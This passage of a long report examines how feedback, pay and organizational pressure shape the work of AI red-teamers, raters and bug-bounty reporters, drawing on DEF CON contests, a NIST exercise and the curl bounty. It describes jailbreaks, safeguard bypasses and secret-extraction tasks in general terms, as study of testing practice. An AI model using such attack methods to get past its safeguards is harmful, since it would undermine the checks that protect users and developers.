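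Software can do some of this testing, which avoids the problem of boredom. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automated methods can produce many attacks but tend either to repeat familiar strategies or to invent new ones that fail. Its researchers tried to correct this by rewarding the attacking model for attacks that both succeeded and differed from its earlier ones. As these methods get better at routine attacks, a human tester's value will depend more on unusual ideas, which a company can't get just by paying for more hours.

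Reusing old attacks can also give a false sense of thoroughness. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly academics, who create or reuse collections of attacks. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. One of them said nobody could ever cover all of it, and another interviewee said new risks appear too often for any collection to be called representative.

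Ten of the 22 had reused existing collections and usually adopted the original creators' ideas about what counts as harmful. One found that a collection covering more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same requests in different words. Nineteen of the 22 tested single prompts rather than longer conversations, although some attacks succeed only after several exchanges.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list Anthropic's 2022 data among the major collections. The data lacks attacks involving computer code, so a tester who relied on it alone would miss them too. That tester could try all 38,961 attacks and truthfully report that none worked, but would have tested only the kinds of attack the crowdworkers had tried.

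### In-house teams and unwelcome findings

Employees who test their own company's models can often see what happens to their findings, but this doesn't always encourage them. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work for technology companies, universities and government projects. Several proposed fixes as well as finding flaws, so they knew more about the results of their work than an outside tester normally would.

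Some red-teamers learned that their managers didn't want to hear about serious problems. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming started only after the product had been built, when major changes were expensive. One said that by the fifth day of a test, the boss was hinting that the "blue team", the people defending the system, should be allowed to win.

Another interviewee had tested weather-prediction software. The red team made it produce fake disaster reports, and managers at first thought the reports might help promote the product on social media. The team then found that it could also shut off sensors connected to the AI system. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders couldn't fix it. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

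Ren and colleagues call this "organizational resistance". The weather team did get outcome feedback, and learned from it that finding a serious flaw gets people into trouble. Testers with that experience have good reason to look for small problems that are easy to fix. Telling red-teamers what happened to their findings is unlikely to motivate them if the company ignored those findings.

In other cases, red-teamers narrowed their own search, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational inertia". One interviewee said that people who know how a model was trained tend to look for the weaknesses they expect from that training, which makes them less creative and leads them to attack where defenders expect it. Another said that a manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid methods already published online, because the engineers would already have fixed those. If the team doesn't try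 the published methods, it can't find out whether they still work.

Working closely with developers helps red-teamers find out whether anyone has fixed the flaws they reported, but it may also lead them to think like the developers and miss what an outsider would notice.

A third problem was companies doing just enough to satisfy regulators. On one social media project, four people divided up a list of forbidden keywords, and each checked whether a chatbot would use the words in their share. They could do this conscientiously without ever looking for a harm that wasn't on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst.

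Red teams also tended to have less power than the people whose work they tested. On one government project, six junior red-teamers tested the work of seventeen senior engineers. A junior tester who depends on those engineers for a reference or a permanent job may hesitate to embarrass them.

These interviews show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. Ren and colleagues found participants through social media and personal contacts, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The researchers heard only the red-teamers' side of most disputes, and some incidents involved ordinary software security as much as the behavior of an AI model. The study didn't measure how many flaws the teams missed, so it can't show how much damage the pressures did.

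### Demoralization

Red-teaming can be discouraging even when managers welcome the findings, because there is always another way for a model to cause harm. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call the task "seemingly Sisyphean" and argue that it can demoralize people who feel their impact is small. They quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who did red-teaming and described it as work "that never will be finished".

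The paper draws lessons from other jobs that involve distressing material or imagined roles, such as acting, therapy, war photography and content moderation. Its most relevant evidence comes from Sarah Roberts's research on content moderators, who felt most motivated when they knew they had made a difference, such as helping to save a child. But they could not reliably find out about such cases because police investigations were confidential. Pendse and colleagues recommend regularly telling red-teamers about their impact, for example by describing safety features that resulted from their work. They also suggest giving each person a variety of projects.

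This recommendation is plausible, but it rests on an analogy rather than new data about red-teamers. Saving a child is a much more vivid result than improving a classifier. The fundraisers worked harder after meeting a scholarship student but not after reading his letter, so a short message about a new safety feature may not have much effect.

Finding flaws can be upsetting. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and others in which red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job, because of the tactics they used and the material they produced. Such red-teamers may take little comfort from hearing that an attack worked, but learning that the developer has since blocked it might help more, because it shows that the attack did some good.

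The 15 people who reviewed the crowdworkers' attacks for Ganguli and colleagues reported little distress. Across 49 survey responses, their average rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.92 for feeling inspired. But their working conditions were unusually good. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour regardless of how many attacks they reviewed, let them skip disturbing ones, and gave them a Slack channel where they could talk to one another and to the researchers. They were also reading attacks rather than writing them.

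Pendse and colleagues suggest that looking after red-teamers could also help them find more flaws. They cite research showing that prolonged, uncontrollable stress may make people less creative, and propose testing whether better support leads to more inventive attacks. A company could run such a test with its existing teams, but it would need to count the kinds of flaws found rather than the number of successful attacks, since a tester can use the same trick repeatedly.

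## What happens to findings from public contests and bug bounties

Labenz learned what happened to his GPT-4 findings mainly by trying OpenAI's products after their release. Public contests and bug bounties give people some feedback much sooner. Contest judges or software award points for successful attacks, and in a bug bounty the system's owner pays outsiders for flaws it accepts as real. But points and payments only show that someone accepted a finding, and the finder may still never learn whether anyone fixed the flaw.

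### Points for attacks at DEF CON

In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked eight language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each contestant had 50 minutes and chose from 21 tasks of varying difficulty, and seven judges scored the results, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with the models. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and graders accepted 2,702 (42%). Independent judges then awarded points to the accepted submissions, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500, so the prizes cost about $5 per accepted submission. Most of the cost came from other needs,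 including 200 laptops and the graders. At a trial event, the organizers had needed about one grader for every five players.

In nearly a quarter of the conversations, people tried to get a model either to reveal a hidden credit card number or to do math wrong. The *Generative Red Team Recap* from AI Village, which hosted the contest, says both tasks were quite possible in a single exchange with any of the models. Only 191 conversations, about 1%, tried to show that a model treated similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently, which required answers about both groups. People with 50 minutes to score points had good reason to choose quick tasks, though hackers may also enjoy extracting a secret more than comparing answers.

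Players learned little beyond their scores. The companies had agreed to take part only if the organizers hid which model was which and waited six months to disclose findings. A player whose attack succeeded therefore couldn't know whose model had failed, or test whether the attack still worked on that company's next release.

A participant's success might not have revealed a flaw in a real product. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, according to a summary of the organizers' final report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The published conversations don't identify which company supplied the model.

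Many players had other reasons to take part. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. A student who had been at DEF CON valued the chance to learn from the experts around her. Another worried that companies were "just harvesting data" from participants. Someone who comes to learn about chatbots may not care much whether a company fixes one, so the silence afterwards probably didn't reduce effort much on the day, though it could affect whether people come back.

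Contests also lose people who register but never take part. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered for a 10-day red-teaming contest in September 2025, but only 217 were active. About 98% of the active players finished the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one. These figures don't show that people lost interest, because registering takes little commitment and the last task was much harder. But counting everyone who registered would more than double the apparent size of the red team.

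### Flaw reports on a single model

Participants in the 2024 event at DEF CON had to provide more evidence and got much more feedback. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tested one open model, OLMo, together with its safety filter, WildGuard, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the system didn't behave as described in its model card, a document that explains what a model is for and how well it performs.

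According to OLMo's card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer doesn't contradict that claim, but four or more in 20 such questions would be fairly strong evidence against it, because a model with a 5% failure rate would have less than a 2% chance of failing that many.

This reasoning works only if the tester reports every attempt. Someone who asked 400 questions would get about 20 failures even if the claim were true, and could submit only those 20. The organizers prevented this by recording every prompt and answer. When judges checked the records, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data.

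Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports. The judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, an average of $37 per report. McGregor and colleagues sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because a report gave an example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw. They don't say how many they accepted. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the judges worked nonstop all weekend to read every submission.

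During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks, attacks that get around a model's safeguards. If a new variation took ten minutes and a systematic report took four hours, a participant would earn $300 an hour from variations and $125 an hour from reports. The judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of that day.

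This frustrated a security engineer who had been relying on them. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and won two $500 payments and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 altogether, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and would not have produced his best work without the stricter rule.

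Judges' comments also motivated Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls submitting eight prompts that got OLMo to give false legal information. A judge replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 prompts. He says this motivated him both financially and personally, and he wrote 12 more.

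Shea-Blymyer also received outcome feedback, because the Allen Institute added a warning to OLMo's model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for an expert. The warning didn't stop OLMo from inventing laws. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard, but the immediate result was better documentation.

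Both stories are about winners, and both men received money, personal attention and useful criticism at the same time. People who left after a rejection might describe the event differently. The judges say that many participants struggled to understand what an acceptable report looked like. It would also have helped participants to know that the judges had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. The judges discovered this while reading the reports.

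### A government exercise without a public report

That October, some of the most successful testers from a national contest took part in a US government exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers chose them from the 30 highest scorers in an online round, which was run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had enrolled 457 people. The testers worked in two teams, testing systems from four companies and judging whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

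WIRED revealed in August 2025 that the government had never published the results. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's account, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days on the exercise and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The systems included Meta's Llama and an avatar generator from Synthesia. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

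Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that opposition to diversity work in particular was a reason. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the explanation comes only from people who were outside the decision or unwilling to give their names.

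In the short post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the testers wrote up the flaws and that the report "was never published". The participant notes that this was in January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

The companies may still have used the findings, because their representatives attended the exercise. The testers also knew what their own teams had found, whereas most players at DEF CON in 2023 did not know what the contest as a whole had found. But they lost the chance for other developers to learn from their work and for NIST to respond publicly to their criticism of its risk list. NIST (2025) did publish a report on the wider pilot program that included the online round. Testers in that round had tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips and reveal film spoilers, which are much less sensitive subjects.

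### Why testers hear so little

Singh and colleagues found that organizations rarely told their red-teaming consultants what they had done about the problems the consultants found. One tester, called David in the study, remembered developers saying they "might use these prompts" to update safety filters and seeming willing to change the content policy. He never found out whether they did either.

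Sometimes the developer has no simple answer. One practitioner said that a company can't base a policy on a single bad output. Someone first has to look for similar failures, decide whether they form a pattern and measure how common they are, and then the company has to choose which problems to work on first. Another interviewee said that fixing a model isn't like patching ordinary software. Retraining a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so some findings influence only the next version.

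A tester's finding may therefore be only one cause of a change made months later. The developers could still have told David whether they had added his prompts to the filter, but someone would have had to record where the prompts came from. Another practitioner told Singh and colleagues that companies hadn't built such "feedback loops".

Outsiders also have trouble learning what happens to the findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including the tests of GPT-4 and the 2023 event at DEF CON. All six found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Organizers published specific examples of harmful behavior in only three cases. They had no standard way of reporting improvements, so Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether developers had adequately dealt with the risks. The researchers found the six cases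 through news stories and public reports, and companies may have done more than they disclosed.

### What AI companies accept

Someone who finds a flaw outside an organized event first has to find a company willing to hear about it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no established way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The companies that explained which AI flaws they would consider were typically those that build the models.

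The policies that do address AI mostly invite reports of flaws that resemble traditional security problems. The table shows how often they treat each kind of flaw as eligible.

| Kind of flaw | Share of policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by repeatedly querying it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to make a model misclassify them | 80% |
| Hidden or malicious instructions that a model follows | 71% |
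| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

Much of what red-teamers look for is in the bottom half of the table. A tester who gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm may have found something more dangerous than a way to copy the model, but is less likely to find a company that accepts the report. Companies have some reason for this, because they can usually agree on whether an attacker has stolen data, while the judges at DEF CON found that the harm in an answer could depend on the user's intentions or culture. Invented facts are also so common that a company could receive thousands of reports about a problem it already knows about.

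Having a policy doesn't guarantee a useful reply. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug hunters consistently complained of slow responses, arguments about how serious a flaw was, and limited feedback. They also describe how Boucher and colleagues reported the same weakness to several companies with commercial language models and got little response. Most of the companies didn't fix it at the time.

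Hospitals depend on a similar kind of reporting, because managers can't prevent repeat mistakes they don't hear about. Evans and colleagues found in 2006 that lack of feedback was among the most common reasons hospital staff gave for not reporting incidents. This is some of the most direct evidence that a lack of feedback discourages reporting, but people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, and asking staff about obstacles doesn't test whether they would report more if they heard back. Hospital workers also come across incidents in the course of their jobs, while red-teamers have to look for flaws. A lack of feedback could plausibly discourage people from searching as well as reporting, but the hospital research doesn't measure that.

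### Paying for each accepted finding

A bounty solves part of the problem of unseen results, because the payment shows that someone read the report and took it seriously. It also rewards results instead of hours, so a company doesn't pay for a tester who makes no effort, though it still has to read the reports that earn nothing.

Suppose an accepted report pays $500 and someone can produce a plausible one in two minutes with a chatbot. Even if only 5% are real, the sender earns an average of $25 per report, or $750 an hour. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each one, the project spends ten hours reviewing for every real flaw it finds. The sender loses nothing when a report is wrong, and has a reason to describe a minor bug as serious if serious bugs pay more.

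The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, started a bug bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, a company that runs such programs. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (curl, 2026) announced that the payments would stop on January 31 to try to reduce what the project called "terror reporting". According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the developers said that the money had encouraged abuse and that invalid reports, many written with AI, were overwhelming their small security team.

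The figures support the complaint. In *SoK*, a November 2026 review of AI's effect on software security, Lbath, Suri and colleagues report that about 5% of the submissions curl received in 2025 proved real. At another project, wolfSSL, 97% did. At half an hour per submission, reviewers would spend about ten hours for each real flaw at curl and about 31 minutes at wolfSSL.

Curl also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but soon decided this was a mistake. In *curl security moves again*, curl (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards. Later that year its maintainer said the project was receiving many high-quality reports, most of them about flaws of low or medium severity.

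The reports might have improved even if curl had kept paying, because AI systems also became much better at finding real bugs in 2026. The case does show that a well-known project can attract plenty of good reports without a bounty. A small company with an obscure product might not attract as many, since programmers can boast about finding a flaw in curl.

The judges at DEF CON in 2024 faced a milder version of the same problem. Their participants' jailbreaks were often real but repetitive, whereas many of the reports sent to curl were false. The judges needed a rule about what was worth knowing, and checking whether each report was true, as would help curl, would not have given them one.

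### How often reports lead to fixes

A real flaw can still go unfixed. Lbath and colleagues compared several programs that look for software bugs, most of which use automated tools, and grouped them by how their reports reach the code's owners. OSS-Fuzz is built into the owners' process. Other programs send outside maintainers either a carefully selected set of reports or reports in bulk.

| How reports reach the owner | Program | Reports | Fixed |
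|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the owner's own process | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports | Project Zero | 376 | 93% |
| Selected reports | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Selected reports | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Bulk reports | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
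| Bulk reports | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| Bulk reports | XBOW, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Bulk reports were much less likely to lead to a fix. The low rate isn't specific to AI, since syzbot's figures come from before language models were finding bugs. Maintainers have limited time and can deal with three serious reports with clear evidence more easily than three hundred of mixed quality.

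Lbath and colleagues warn that the route can't explain the whole difference, because the programs also differ in the software they examine and in how valid, serious and old their reports are. Maintainers had years to fix the bugs Project Zero reported, while some of Anthropic's reports may have been recent when the count ended in November 2026. The closest to a fair comparison is between the two rows for Anthropic, where maintainers had fixed a quarter of the reports that a firm reviewed and only a twentieth of those sent directly. But the reviewed reports may have been more serious or older, unless Anthropic chose them at random.

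These rates are for software bugs, which usually have a definite fix. Rates for flaws in chatbots would be harder to calculate, because a fix may block only the prompts that a tester reported.

People whose reports do lead to a fix often have to wait for it. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes security flaws to software companies and gives them 120 days to respond. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. Google's Chrome browser team was faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026. A weekend contest or short contract has usually ended by the time a fix is made, so the tester will hear about it only if someone has kept their contact details and remembers to tell them.

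## Designing programs that sustain careful work

Keeping a tester's contact details costs almost nothing, but other ways of sustaining careful work take money or staff time, and some can make the work worse. Which to use depends on what has gone wrong. For example, higher pay won't help a rater who misunderstands the instructions. If reading slowly would halve a rater's income, good advice won't help much.

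### A statement of purpose and use

A company can tell raters most of what they need in a few sentences. For example, it could write, "These answers come from a chatbot for hospital pharmacists. Your labels will help train it to give correct doses. Pharmacists may act on what it tells them." This tells raters whose needs to consider without naming the client. That may matter more than any boost to motivation, since knowing the purpose of a task has had clearer effects on how much people do than on how accurately they do it.

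The statement takes an hour to write, and raters can read it in a minute. Most participants in *Opting In?* skipped optional information about AI training, so the company should put the statement on the task page instead of behind a link. The company could also ask raters a question about the statement before they start.

Task designers sometimes have reasons to tell workers less. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdsourced tasks involving sensitive material, such as labeling hate speech or trying to make a model produce it. The interviews were about warning workers of distressing content, but some of the arguments also apply to explaining a task's purpose.

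Several designers feared that a warning would influence people's answers or discourage the people whose reactions they most wanted. One recommended saying that a study was collecting opinions about a computer system, without mentioning that it was looking for concerns. Others worried that warnings and screening would shrink the pool of workers and delay the project.

Some designers believed that warnings improved the data. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly, and others thought honest employers attracted more attentive workers. These are impressions rather than test results. Company rules often didn't settle whether workers would be warned. One designer's employer had guidelines on informing workers, but the designer said nobody would face consequences for ignoring them.

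Withholding a task's purpose to avoid influencing answers is reasonable when a developer wants people's spontaneous reactions. It makes less sense when raters are supposed to apply a policy, because they have to guess what the policy is for. Even a developer who wants spontaneous reactions can warn people about the kind of material they will see and explain the purpose afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a student project that recommended telling workers at the start what an assignment involves and letting them move to a less disturbing one. The students had heard about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide.

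### Error feedback

Telling people about their mistakes can teach them what to look for, and it shows them that someone is checking. Feedback usually improves performance. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 66% of the people who received none. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse, and chance could not account for this.

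On average, positive and negative feedback had similar effects. In their later summary, *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi argue that the effect depends on where feedback directs people's attention. "You missed the invented citation in answer B" directs a rater's attention to the task, while "You are in the bottom fifth of raters" makes them think about their own standing, which leaves less attention for reading. Feedback that included praise or destructive criticism was less effective, probably for the same reason.

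Feedback also helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so the raters who need it most, such as those comparing long answers in a field they hardly know, may benefit less from it. Kluger and DeNisi recommend tying feedback to goals that people already have and testing whether it works.

*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) tested feedback for Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $1.50 for writing reviews of six products they owned. Some received no feedback. Others assessed each of their reviews using a checklist, which asked, for example, whether they had compared the product with others. For the rest, an expert filled in the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next review.

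The expert rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group the worker was in. Reviews averaged 5.69 without feedback, 6.35 with self-assessment and 6.01 with expert feedback. The two kinds of assessment didn't differ significantly, although workers revised their reviews more when the feedback came from the expert. The expert spent about 60 hours, or roughly four minutes per review, while workers took about six minutes to write one. A checklist that workers fill in themselves costs much less.

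The evidence for both methods is weaker than these averages suggest. The groups didn't differ clearly in how many checklist items their reviews satisfied, or in the ratings that other Mechanical Turk workers gave them. Also, 47% of those who received no feedback left before finishing, as did 61% of those assessed by an expert and 78% of those who assessed themselves. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that poor workers may have quit when they realized how much effort the job would take, which would explain part of the checklist's effect on the average.

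Self-assessment is also a poor way to measure quality. Workers rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated the same reviews 6.1.

A second experiment involved work closer to writing "stumpers". Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of producing difficult reading-comprehension questions. One group just wrote questions, and another also had to explain each one. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote in three rounds, with feedback after each. Experts did the assessing for one of these groups, while the best workers took over most of it in the other.

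The researchers measured difficulty by comparing people's scores with those of two language models of the time. When everyone agreed on a question's answer, a larger gap meant the question was hard for the models but still fair to people.

| How workers wrote the questions | People's lead over RoBERTa | People's lead over UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or feedback | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
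| Wrote an explanation | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Training, with feedback mostly from other workers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Training, with feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Workers who received expert feedback wrote the hardest questions, but the researchers also dropped the weakest workers after each round. Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, 20% reached the final round. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback, from training or from choosing better writers. The harder questions were also no better for training a model, though the datasets may have been too small to show a benefit.

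The workers who assessed one another agreed much less than the experts did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers scored 0.33 and the experts 0.65. A vendor that saves money by having inexperienced raters correct each other may be giving them feedback that is little better than another opinion.

Asking people to explain their questions failed because many of the explanations were stock phrases. In a sample, about 48% were copies or near copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial. A checklist with specific questions, such as "Did you open the source?", may be harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, but raters can still tick every box without doing the checks.

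Software can give some feedback immediately. In *LabelAId* (2024), people who saw automatic warnings about possible mistakes labeled more precisely than a control group but produced fewer labels (1,483 compared with 2,091). How often they looked at screens showing common mistakes did not correlate with their accuracy, so those examples may not have caused the improvement.

Error feedback helps raters most on verifiable points, such as a wrong dose or an ignored instruction. On matters of taste, it mostly teaches them to imitate the reviewer. A company that explains a check item has to replace it, because raters may share the answer, so it could save its explanations for items it is about to retire.

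Nangia and colleagues' experts spent an average of 30 minutes per worker on feedback in each round, which would cost $50 at $100 an hour. Suppose that feedback raised a rater's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Since the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2p − 1)², as explained earlier, each new label would be worth 1.32 of the old ones. At $1 per label, the feedback would pay for itself after about 160 labels. A vendor whose projects often end after two days has much less reason to pay for it than one that keeps its raters for months.

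### Why outcome feedback is hard to give

A developer can't tell a rater what one preference label did. If it trained a reward model on 100,000 labels and then retrained it without one of them, the difference would usually be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

A batch of 10,000 labels is easier to evaluate. The developer can train one reward model with the batch and another without it, then test both on the same comparisons. With 2,000 test comparisons and accuracy around 70%, each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a four-point gain from the batch would be fairly easy to detect. This takes an extra training run, but laboratories already pause projects to see how new data affects their models, so they may already have much of the information.

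Time is another obstacle, since a project may end long before anyone fixes a flaw. Hearing about the fix afterwards can't improve the finished work, but it could affect whether someone accepts the next project and how seriously they take it.

Companies' need for secrecy makes it harder to show testers the results of their work. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop about AI testing, calls it understandable that companies don't publish the details of their tests, because those details can reveal proprietary data or help attackers. A status report to one tester reveals much less, but a tester who learns that a flaw remains open knows that the attack still works, so a company might reasonably keep the status of its most dangerous flaws to itself.

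News about the results of the work may also have to pass through a vendor. The laboratory has to tell the vendor what happened, and the vendor has to know which workers were involved. Companies can solve this by assigning a permanent ID number to each batch or finding, so the laboratory can report back without learning the workers' names.

### Batch summaries and status reports

Programs could send raters a summary of what happened to their batch. A fictional example might read: "In March, 212 of you compared 18,000 pairs of answers about medicines. We set aside the first 2,000 because our instructions about length were unclear. We used the rest to train a reward model, which now gives the answer with the correct dose a higher score in 81% of our tests, up from 76%. It still gives higher scores to answers that sound too certain."

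This doesn't name a product or make claims about what any individual contributed. It also includes bad news, which makes the good news more believable. The remark about discarded labels needs care, because workers in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment were less accurate when they expected their labels to be thrown away. Raters have less reason to conclude that accuracy doesn't matter if they learn afterwards that the labels were discarded because of a faulty instruction, and that the company has corrected it.

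A red-teamer's finding can have its own status, as a parcel does.

| Message to the tester | What the company has to know |
|---|---|
| "We have your report." | Who sent it |
| "We got the same result", or "We couldn't repeat it." | Which model version each person used |
| "Someone had already reported this." | Which earlier report matches |
| "We have decided not to change this, because..." | Who decided, and why |
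| "Your prompts no longer work on the new version." | The result of running them again |

The last message is worded to avoid promising anything about other prompts. CSET suggests measuring, for different versions of a model, how much a prompt has to change before it gets past the safeguards. A company could then tell a tester that an attack that once needed four changed words now needs thirty. That would be more informative than "fixed", and it might give the tester an idea for another attack.

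Systems for collecting users' findings can keep some of these records. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where ordinary users look for harmful or biased results from an image generator. Users fill in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. Other users can then discuss the report and say whether they understand the harm.

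In a trial, 45 university students examined the image generator Stable Diffusion and submitted 164 reports. Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry then looked at the results. They found the reports useful and could imagine using the reporting system in their own work, but the study didn't track whether any report led to a change in a model.

The site also showed students which topics others had covered. Twelve of the 45 said this encouraged them to try neglected topics, though race and gender still made up more than two-thirds of the tags for affected groups. This gives testers a kind of information about how their work is useful, since they can see where it would add something.

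Deng and colleagues divide the process into exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying, with no step in which the developer replies. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with AI agents that suggest tests and draft reports, and a dashboard that combines the findings for practitioners. The workflow ends when practitioners review the evidence. Adding a column to the dashboard that shows testers what the practitioners decided would let them see what came of their work.

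But status messages can discourage testers who should keep reporting. Deng and colleagues had 84 crowdworkers check the reports. The checkers usually understood the harm, but in a few cases most of them didn't, although everyone on the research team did. The researchers suspect that some of these reports came from members of groups with few people among the checkers. A blunt "not confirmed" could lead such testers to stop reporting problems that only they are likely to notice.

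Companies may also be tempted to exaggerate. A company that tells every worker "Your work is making AI safer for millions of people" can't know whether that is true, even if it sounds better than "we haven't decided what to do with your labels". Workers who discover that a project was canceled, or that an attack still works, will have reason to distrust the next message. Flattery also has the problem Kluger and DeNisi found with praise, and it might encourage the moral licensing List and Momeni described.

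Even honest feedback about outcomes can distort labels, because raters who want a chatbot to refuse less may slant their ratings more once they hear that their choices are having that effect. The company can reduce this risk by waiting until a batch closes to share results, and by reporting progress on things that everyone wants, such as correct drug doses.

### Paying for the time careful work takes

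Paying raters for adequate time means they don't lose money by reading carefully. In a study by Mao and colleagues, workers who searched graphs for signs of planets were slower and more accurate when paid by the minute, and each graph cost 40% more. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile for preference labels depends on how much accuracy improves.

Suppose a rater earns $16 an hour and has four minutes per comparison, so each label costs $1.07. Allowing six minutes raises the cost to $1.60. If accuracy starts at 70%, it has to reach about 74.5% for the developer to get the same precision for its money:

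(2 × 0.745 − 1)² / (2 × 0.70 − 1)² ≈ 1.5

This assumes raters make random errors. If hurrying leads them to take the same shortcut, the extra two minutes could be worthwhile even with a smaller improvement.

A company could set time limits by testing when extra time stops improving accuracy on check items, but it would still have to watch for people who spend that time on something else.

Red-teamers also need to be paid for careful attempts that fail. A company could pay for their time, ask for a record of what they tried, and offer a modest bonus for finding a new kind of flaw. One of the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study suggested a similar bonus for exploring categories that nobody had covered. The company would have to define the categories carefully, or testers might describe old flaws in new words to earn the bonus.

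Better pay and better instructions can work together. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) gave 307 people clear rules, incomplete rules or general standards, and offered half of them higher pay. Clear rules and higher pay both increased performance.

### Letting workers question instructions

Even clear rules don't cover every case. A rater may not know whether a correct answer that exceeds the requested length should rank above a shorter one with a small mistake. If raters have nobody to ask, each makes up their own rule, and the developer sees only the resulting disagreement.

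Direct contact with the people who want the data seems to help. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year as they created conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. One group worked inside the company and could communicate directly with the researchers. The other worked for an outside service, whose representative relayed all questions, instructions and feedback.

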